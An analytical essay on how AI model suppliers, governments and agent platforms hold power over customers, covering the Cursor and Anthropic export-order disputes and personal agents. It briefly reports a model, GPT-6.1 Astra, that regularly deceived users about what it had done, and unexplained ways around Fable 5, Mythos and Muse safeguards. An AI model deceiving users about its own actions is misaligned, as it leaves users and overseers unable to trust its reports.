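OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it was cancelling Cursor's contract because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It did not accuse Cursor of a breach. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited period in which to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, and said that Cursor would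 not receive future models, including the forthcoming Astra. A supplier can thus let a customer's product fall behind its rivals by withholding new models, without cutting off existing ones.

The withdrawal also had a commercial side, since OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, concluded that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and made access to models a means of competing.

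*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI never cut off Cursor and instead extended its access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Users now have access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

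Cursor never had to replace OpenAI's models, but it had alternatives. It had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI in July and included it in every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices.

Cursor also had its own coding models, called Composer, built on open models from the developer Moonshot. Amplifying describes Composer as a response to Cursor's dependence on Anthropic, which had launched a rival coding tool. Anthropic had also depended on Cursor, which reportedly once accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and a supplier has a strong reason not to cut off a customer that large.

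Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic's terms gave it broader grounds than OpenAI had for dropping Cursor, yet Anthropic was adding capacity. Anthropic had been buying computing from SpaceX for five months. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report that draws on TechCrunch, puts these payments at a reported $1.25 billion a month. Because SpaceX could withhold computing and Anthropic could withhold models, each had reason to be careful with the other.

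OpenAI's threat may have won it the new protections. If so, OpenAI directed one part of a customer's conduct by threatening to cut it off. It gained no say over which programs Cursor's agents write. Neither company has explained the reversal. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power, but notes that nothing confirms them.

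The customers in the Microsoft and OpenAI cases could switch to other suppliers, so neither case shows whether a company can keep its own aims while it depends on a supplier it cannot replace.

### What an update can change

A model supplier can change how a customer's agents behave, which a host usually cannot do. Suppose the wholesaler's agent normally refunds the price of broken plates. The supplier then updates the model to be more careful with money, and the agent starts asking for photographs and offering replacements. The wholesaler's policy on complaints has changed even though its instructions to the agent are the same. If 300 other companies use the same model for complaints, their customers may notice the change as well.

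This gives the supplier some power to direct, but the power is limited because an update that applies to every account cannot easily be tailored to one wholesaler. A supplier could target a single customer by adding hidden instructions to that customer's requests, but this would be a serious breach of trust if discovered. A cloud host that wanted to change the complaints policy would have to tamper with the wholesaler's program or records. If one company is both host and model supplier, the difference between the two kinds of power disappears.

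Customers can partly protect themselves against unwanted updates. Suppliers often sell model versions that stay the same until the supplier retires them. The wholesaler could also keep 200 old complaints with the decisions it was happy with, run them through each new version, and look for differences. This would catch a change in refunds but might miss a change in how the agent handles a rare case that is not among the 200. A customer that runs its own copy of the weights avoids unwanted updates altogether, but needs the hardware and expertise to do so.

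### How many suppliers there are

Good figures on market share are scarce. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, states that in 2023 the three largest cloud providers had 74 per cent of the world market and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. The effective number of cloud providers was at most about 5.5, which assumes that the three were equal in size and many tiny firms shared the rest. The effective number of GPU makers was at most 1.2.

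The OECD found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of the 47 offered a model with the best performance available at its price, up from two about three years earlier.

Actual use looks more concentrated, since nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* relied on models from three developers. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers revenue instead, and that share implies an effective number of AI start-ups of at most about 2.5. This figure excludes Google, which is not a start-up.

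Concentration among suppliers matters most when a customer needs to leave, because it limits the number of places it can go.

### Falling prices and the cost of leaving

Some economists and lawyers worry that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, however they split the output. AI appears to fit because training a model is very expensive and each answer is cheap. A firm with many users can also collect more data to improve its model, and a better model attracts more users.

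In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagreed, arguing that training the best model is enormously expensive but that training an equally good one six months later is cheap. One reason is that capability follows a power law in computing, so each further gain requires much more computing than the last. If, for illustration, a model's error rate fell with the tenth root of the computing used to train it, a rival that used a tenth as much would make only about 26 per cent more errors. Better training methods also reduce the cost of matching an older model. They added that developers now rely less on user data, because models improve mostly by practising on problems in virtual environments that engineers build.

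The OECD data support them on models. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, and developers typically stayed at the frontier for only a few months. If a follower is about six months behind, a customer who loses access to the best model loses about six months of progress. This would hardly matter to the wholesaler, whose agent answers complaints about plates, but it could matter a lot to a security company whose opponents have the newest model.

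Suppliers measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill. The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than earlier uses of AI. If the price falls by 80 per cent and an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before.

Customers can also find it hard to leave a supplier in a competitive market. Suppose it would cost the wholesaler £120,000 to rewrite its instructions, test another model and retrain staff, and that it plans three years ahead. Its supplier could then charge up to £40,000 a year more than a rival before switching paid off. Falling prices elsewhere help the wholesaler by limiting what its supplier can charge, but the supplier doesn't have to match them in full. A new customer with nothing to rewrite can choose the cheapest suitable model.

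The OECD expects the risks to grow where companies sell several layers at once. A company that sells cloud services, models and office software can bundle them, favour its own products and make switching more expensive. The OECD also warns that cybersecurity worries could add to this, because customers may prefer one large supplier for everything.

Goldstein and Salib left cloud computing and chips out of their analysis because these markets mostly predate the AI boom and others have studied them at length. Their argument therefore does not show that customers can easily replace a host. A cheap follower model still has to run on someone's machines, and the OECD considers cloud provision and chip manufacturing structurally concentrated. The strongest reason to worry about dependence is in these two markets.

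### A right to switch, but not to stay

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has let cloud customers switch providers with two months' notice and move their data and other digital assets within 30 days, The Next Web reported. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch. If the wholesaler operated in the EU, it could give notice on 1 March and expect to have moved by the end of May. The law would reduce the financial part of its £120,000, but not the cost of testing a new model.

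It is uncertain whether the rules apply to access to a model over the internet. The law broadly defines the services it covers, but nobody had ruled on this when The Next Web reported in August 2026. Even if the rules apply, the wholesaler could take its instructions and records with it but not the model's behaviour.

The rules also protect only customers who choose to leave. If the supplier ends the relationship, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor, customers depend on whatever notice their contract gives. Cursor's 76 days' notice was about two weeks shorter than the roughly three months a cloud customer could take to leave under the Act. The programmers who used Cursor had no part in negotiating its contract with OpenAI.

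A law could require suppliers to give notice before they withdraw service, but it might have forced Microsoft to keep serving Unit 8200 for months after the review found evidence against the unit. An exception for customers who break the terms would solve this. That exception might not have covered OpenAI, which feared a future breach by Cursor's new owner, and a court would have had to decide whether past conduct by Musk's other companies was enough to qualify. A notice period would also do little to protect customers if a government ordered a supplier to withdraw a model, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

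## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government issued an order that took both models offline.

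### Eighteen days in June

The order, a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners on its own staff, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

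Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Its engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
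| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | The approved US organisations, while talks about other partners continued |

### How a rule about foreigners stopped Americans

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as sending it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order used this concept, and that "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It had to know each user's nationality, and the order took effect at once. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check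 nationality in real time.

Requests from agents make the problem harder. If the restaurant supply wholesaler were American, the key in its agent's requests would identify its account but not the people who read the answers. If it had 50 office staff and one in twenty workers in its trade were a foreign national, the chance that it employed at least one would be about 92 per cent. A supplier that had to be certain would have to turn away nearly every such account until it had checked the staff, which it could not do in an evening.

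Anthropic also sold its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer who bought from two of these hosts would have kept access if one had broken down or closed the account. The second host did not help in this case, because the order applied to the models wherever Anthropic supplied them, and Anthropic had to restore access on each cloud afterwards. Both hosts depended on Anthropic, which had to obey the US government. The three hosts are American companies too, so the department could probably have written to them directly.

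Amazon, one of the hosts, also helped cause the shutdown. Its researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

### What customers and allies did

Anthropic's older models stayed online, so Fable 5 customers could go back to one of those or try a rival's. It is unclear how many did either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their AI users. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

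The loss mattered more to people who defend computer networks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, wrote that the order angered Europeans and that Chinese competitors gained ground. It is uncertain whether any European government formally asked for an exemption. The decision would have been Washington's, not Anthropic's, and partners abroad had to wait while the company negotiated with the Commerce Department about wider access.

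### The security case and its critics

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and that officials sent the letter after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

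Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

These risks are plausible. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a foreign intelligence service had used either model to find such flaws, it would still know about them after a ban. That is a reason to act before finishing the investigation, especially when one of the models is already on general sale.

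Anthropic replied that the reported method had exposed nothing special, because several weaker models found the same flaws in the company's own tests. Lutnick's letter included no evidence to compare with those results. Anthropic also warned that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

Some of the order's sharpest critics wanted more regulation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts two days before the order. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer has supported several attempts at AI oversight, called export control the fastest and least accountable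 tool the government had. Ten days before the export control order, the president had signed an order that set up voluntary reviews and avoided licensing.

The need for speed explains why the government acted before finishing its inquiries, but not why the rule covered Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. However, a narrower order might have had the same result, because Anthropic could not identify Russian users, or foreigners in general, in one evening.

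### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The department can therefore issue them quickly, and few people can object beforehand.

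The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the department concluded in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights.

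The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can acquire part of the technology by training its own model on large numbers of such answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion's lawsuit challenged that authority, but the government withdrew the controls a week after the suit began.

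### What Anthropic gave and what the government gained

Anthropic had refused requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Once the order had legal force, Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated. It trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its strongest new models, tell them about serious misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for government tests. 9to5Mac reported that Lutnick's final letter made similar commitments part of the settlement.

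So the government, which could only stop the models, gained some influence over how Anthropic releases later ones. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed and to alter the approved list at any time.

Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that investors might hesitate over a company whose products the government could switch off. The administration said it did not want to harm the industry, and federal agencies were among those that wanted Mythos 5 back. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. The government could approve Mythos 5's users by name, which was impossible for Fable 5, a product sold to hundreds of millions of people.

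The pressure also reached OpenAI. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request, and shared the list of participants with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) described the partners as vetted. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. A customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI's newest model would therefore have faced limits requested by the same government. Asked in July whether he could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

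### The Pentagon's label

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Defense Department. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which allowed him to shut its products out of military contracts. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it.

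Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, filing both suits on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked one label, and on 27 August she struck it down. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, and that the law behind the label applies only when the risk comes from an adversary.

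On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had told officials that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

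Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. A developer keeps some influence over a model it has handed over through what the model will refuse to do. An army has good reason to care about this, though it could also buy from another developer.

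The label goes further than a decision not to buy because it also affects what other contractors may use. In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their complaint that Hegseth announced the decision before supplying the reasons for it. They also warned that developers would avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

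Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) put it, and the second label remained in force despite the California victory.

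Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it could bear the loss. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### Whether a firm and a state are two powers

The US order was able to take the models offline worldwide in June because Anthropic was subject to American law. Throughout the 18 days, Anthropic still held the weights, cloud providers had machines to run them, and customers were willing to pay. Most other governments could have banned the models at home but not switched them off worldwide. The order could not have disabled an open-weight model that a customer already ran on its own machines abroad.

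Anthropic and the government can each refuse the other, but they have unequal power over each other. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms and was still refusing them nine months later, so the government could not make it supply what it did not want to. If Anthropic withdraws from military work, the Pentagon loses one supplier among several. The Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's two best products offline for every customer in the world. Multipolarity requires that neither side can stop the other, so this relationship was not multipolar.

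The best argument on the other side is that the American state is itself divided. The Commerce Department made peace with Anthropic in June while the Pentagon kept its label on the company, Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon, and members of Congress from both parties criticised Kessler's bureau. A company protected by courts that the executive obeys has some independence that the executive cannot take away. Here that protection was incomplete, because Judge Lin blocked one of the Pentagon's labels less than three weeks after Anthropic sued but the other stayed in force. It was also too slow against the export order, which took the models offline in a single evening. If the Commerce Department had to justify such an order to a judge before it took effect, or within a day or two afterwards, Anthropic would come much closer to being a second power.

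## Personal agents run on a few companies' platforms

By the autumn of 2026, any adult in the United States could get a personal agent for free. A personal agent reads its user's email and calendar, fills in forms, books travel and buys things. If everyone had one, people who could never afford a human assistant could have software argue with the phone company for them. This would give individuals more power over the firms they deal with, but it would also send many private decisions through the few companies that run the agents.

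Meta launched Muse in September. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* lists the basic version as free and heavier use at $20 or $100 a month. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI released dots at the end of the month, at first to subscribers on plans that start at $100. Anthropic announced Duet in October for Americans on a waiting list. Google offers Gemini Spark to paying subscribers, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office.

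Suppose a parent asks Muse to find and buy a pram. As Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains, the agent uses a browser on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud. It searches shops, compares prams and fills in the order. A separate program, Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the parent when necessary. Once the parent agrees to the purchase, Stripe's payment service, Link, issues a card number that works only once. The parent chose the task and approved the price, while Meta supplied the model, the machine and Sentinel, and picked the payment service.

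### What the user decides and what the operator decides

The operator is the company that runs the agent. It shares most decisions with the user, but not equally.

| | The user decides | The operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Which apps the agent may open, and whether it may send email or only read it | Which apps the agent can work with |
| **Approval** | Whether to allow an email or a purchase | Which actions need no approval, and which the agent refuses even with it |
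| **Defaults** | Whether to change a setting | The setting everyone starts with |
| **Ranking** | Which of the suggested prams to buy | How the agent searches, and which prams it puts first |
| **Commercial partners** | Whether to buy from a partner | Which shops and payment firms to sign deals with |
| **Memory** | What to tell the agent and what it should forget | Where to keep the memory, and whether a rival's agent can read it |
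| **Updates** | Whether to go on using the agent | Which model to use, and when to change it |

Meta and Anthropic both limit what looks like the user's strongest power, approving an agent's actions. Muse carries out tasks that Meta considers "low-risk" without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* reports that Anthropic's Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user approves. That rule probably prevents some ruinous mistakes, but a user who wants Duet to move savings to a better account can't overrule it.

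Defaults matter because most people don't change them. Meta may use people's conversations with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. Google's defaults favour its own products. *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises that the agent works with Gmail, Docs and Sheets with no set-up.

The operator's interests could differ most from the user's in how the agent ranks products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If one shop sells a pram for $300 and pays a 5 per cent commission, and another sells the same pram for $290 and pays none, a parent who follows Muse's suggestion to buy from the first shop pays $10 more and Meta earns $15. There is no evidence that Muse favours shops that pay commission, but a parent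 who sees only the suggestion would have trouble finding out. Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, although it told Engadget that shopping through Muse could "indirectly" affect the adverts people see.

Operators also make decisions that help users. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, and built dots on the older model instead. Users had no say in that decision, and they would have had none if OpenAI had chosen the newer model. The operator sets the limits and general behavior of all the agents, and users only direct the tasks of their own.

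### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

The number of agents is a poor measure of how widely this power is spread. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz examined the site's exposed database and found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so anyone could have added millions with a few lines of code. People could also post while pretending to be agents.

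The effective number of owners was therefore at most 17,000. If one person had registered a third of the agents and the others had split the rest equally, it would have been about nine. Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's research, described Moltbook in Fortune (2026) as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Nagli could also edit any post on the site and, with the credentials he found, pose as any agent. Until he helped Moltbook fix the flaws, one outsider with the same access could have posted as all 1.5 million agents, whoever owned them.

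Muse probably has nearly as many owners as agents, because few people need two agents. Its owners would number in the millions, but Meta runs all of their agents.

### Trading through a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how an operator's choice of model can affect a user. For a week in December 2025, the company ran a market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should bargain, then turned the answers into instructions for that agent. The agents traded the employees' belongings on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

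Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Anthropic kept the difference secret until the end. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

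People with the stronger agent did better as both sellers and buyers. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

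Some employees wanted their agents to haggle hard and others wanted them to be nice to colleagues, but the style they asked for made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. The model, which Anthropic had assigned, mattered more than the bargaining style.

Participants didn't seem to notice. They rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, but the survey can't rule out that people noticed a little.

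Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups of AI agents behave, pointed out in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) that people can see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. The employees had an advantage because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they filled in the survey. An ordinary shopper sees only one result, so has even less chance of spotting a weak agent.

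The participants in this small experiment were volunteers who worked together, the sums were low, and one company supplied every agent. In an ordinary market, a car dealer would have a reason to pay for the best agent, and a customer with a free one might lose more than a few dollars. But the gap could shrink if cheap models learn to haggle well enough that a better one adds little.

### Shops and banks that refuse agents

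An agent can only do errands on websites that allow it. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* reported that in September 2026, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the site.

Amazon gave security reasons. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, can open customers' account pages and order histories, and appears to capture and store their login details. Meta says that Muse can use a password without seeing it. Both could be right, because the password is in secure storage that the agent can't read but that is on a machine in Meta's cloud. Amazon's worry is plausible, since Reuters reported that Meta had delayed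 the launch after employees found security holes and ways around the safeguards.

Amazon has a competitive reason to block Muse because it has its own shopping agents. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) described the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. When shoppers send Muse, they don't see Amazon's adverts and suggestions, and Meta learns what they wanted. One of Amazon's agents, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites. Amazon says that the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. This is more open than Muse, but Amazon objected that Meta had not asked permission first, and an opt-out doesn't require permission either.

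Amazon had already acted against Comet, a browser with a shopping agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. A court ruling has since weakened Amazon's argument that such agents break the federal law against hacking, though Amazon could still sue over violations of its terms of service. It may also be waiting for a better deal, since its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that it is talking to other firms that want to run shopping agents.

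Banks have a stronger case on security. Steve Dempsey, a technology commentator, noted in The Journal that JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America are all shutting outside agents out of customer accounts. He accepted that a bank may be right to do so if an agent could wipe out someone's life savings regardless of its instructions. But banks also profit when customers don't bother to move their money. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 0.5 per cent gives up about $350 a year if another bank pays 4 per cent. An agent could move the money whenever a better rate appeared.

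Delta Air Lines also stops agents from booking flights, and Yelp, a review site, admits only those in its paid licensing programme. One test of whether a site restricts agents for security or for business reasons is whether it would admit any agent that met published security conditions. A site that admits only agents whose makers pay or sign a deal is probably protecting its business.

TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* notes that few people let agents buy things for them yet, so the blocks have little effect on shoppers for now. Amazon's ability to refuse Meta's agent shows that the two companies are independent of each other in this respect, but shoppers have no say in the dispute. Meta has responded to the wider problem of getting access to retailers by signing deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A start-up with a few thousand users would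 struggle to get the same deals, so although blocking can limit Meta's power now, it can also protect Meta from smaller rivals later.

### Whether agents will entrench large firms

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, thinks a few companies are likely to win the market for personal agents. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* he argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so developers need another way to keep their customers, and agents give them one. After a year, an agent knows the user's tastes and is connected to their bank, calendar and email, and its operator has deals with their favourite shops, which makes it harder to leave than a chatbot. Meanwhile, the largest firms bundle agents with products people already use, restrict rivals' access to those products and buy up challengers.

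CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that Duet carries over the memory and connected apps from a user's Claude account, so existing customers have little to set up. Meta's announcement says users can make Muse forget things, but mentions no way to move its memory to another company's agent.

Like the wholesaler, individual users face a cost of moving. If teaching a new agent the same things took ten hours, and the user valued an hour at $20, the move would cost $200 in time. If the old agent's deals were $5 a month worse than a rival's, the user would need 40 months to recover that cost. The user would also have to notice the $5 difference, and Project Deal suggests that many would not.

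There is also evidence against von Thun, who concedes that the market is still competitive. Muse was new in September, and Instinct, a start-up with a messaging-based agent, has raised $1 billion. Users may also be able to ask an old agent to write down everything it has learned about them, then give that text to a new one. This would reduce the ten hours considerably, although it wouldn't transfer the operator's deals with shops. The products are too new for anyone to have measured how many people leave them.

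Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab expects a far more open result. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* describes his example of a prediabetic 70-year-old woman in rural India who wants to attend a festival in a nearby city. Her agent buys the train ticket, negotiates a rate at a hotel within walking distance of a clinic and plans meals that suit her condition. Raskar compares AI today to the era of mainframes, the large central computers that only big organisations could run. As computing gets cheaper, he expects people to own agents as they came to own personal computers. His research initiative, Project NANDA, works on what a network of these agents would need, including ways to prove their identity, registries for finding one another and standards for working together.

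The comparison with personal computers only partly supports Raskar. Most owners of those computers depended on Microsoft's operating system, so one company made many decisions for them. But Microsoft couldn't easily switch off a computer in someone's kitchen or read the letters on it, whereas Meta can switch off a Muse. Owning the machine would therefore mainly reduce the operator's power to stop the agent. Registries could restore some of that power, because an agent is hard to find once a registry deletes it. The woman's agent also can't help her if the railway and the hotel refuse to deal with it.

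### Which remedies change who directs the agent

Von Thun proposes that governments stop large firms from favouring their own agents, make it easy to switch between services, ban invasive surveillance and require agents to act in their users' interests. Dempsey wants common standards for agents' access to websites. Meta has promised a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. Agents that people run on their own computers would do the most to reduce these companies' control.

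| Remedy | What it would change | Who would direct the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban on favouring a firm's own agent** | Rival agents could compete on more equal terms | The operator the user picks |
| **Easy switching** | Users could leave and take their memory and connections with them | The new operator |
| **Access standards** | Websites could no longer refuse an agent just because of who made it | The same operator |
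| **Ban on invasive surveillance** | Operators could collect less about users | The same operator |
| **Encryption with the user's key** | Meta could not read the user's data | Meta |
| **Duty to act for the user** | Courts or regulators could punish disloyal choices | The operator, within limits |
| **Agent on the user's own machine** | No company could change the model or read the memory without permission | The user |

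Easy switching could make operators more careful, since a user who disliked one company's ranking could go to another, but operators would still make all the decisions they make now. This only works if people can recognise a bad agent. Independent testers could help by sending several agents on the same errand and publishing the prices they got, much as Anthropic did when it ran its market four times.

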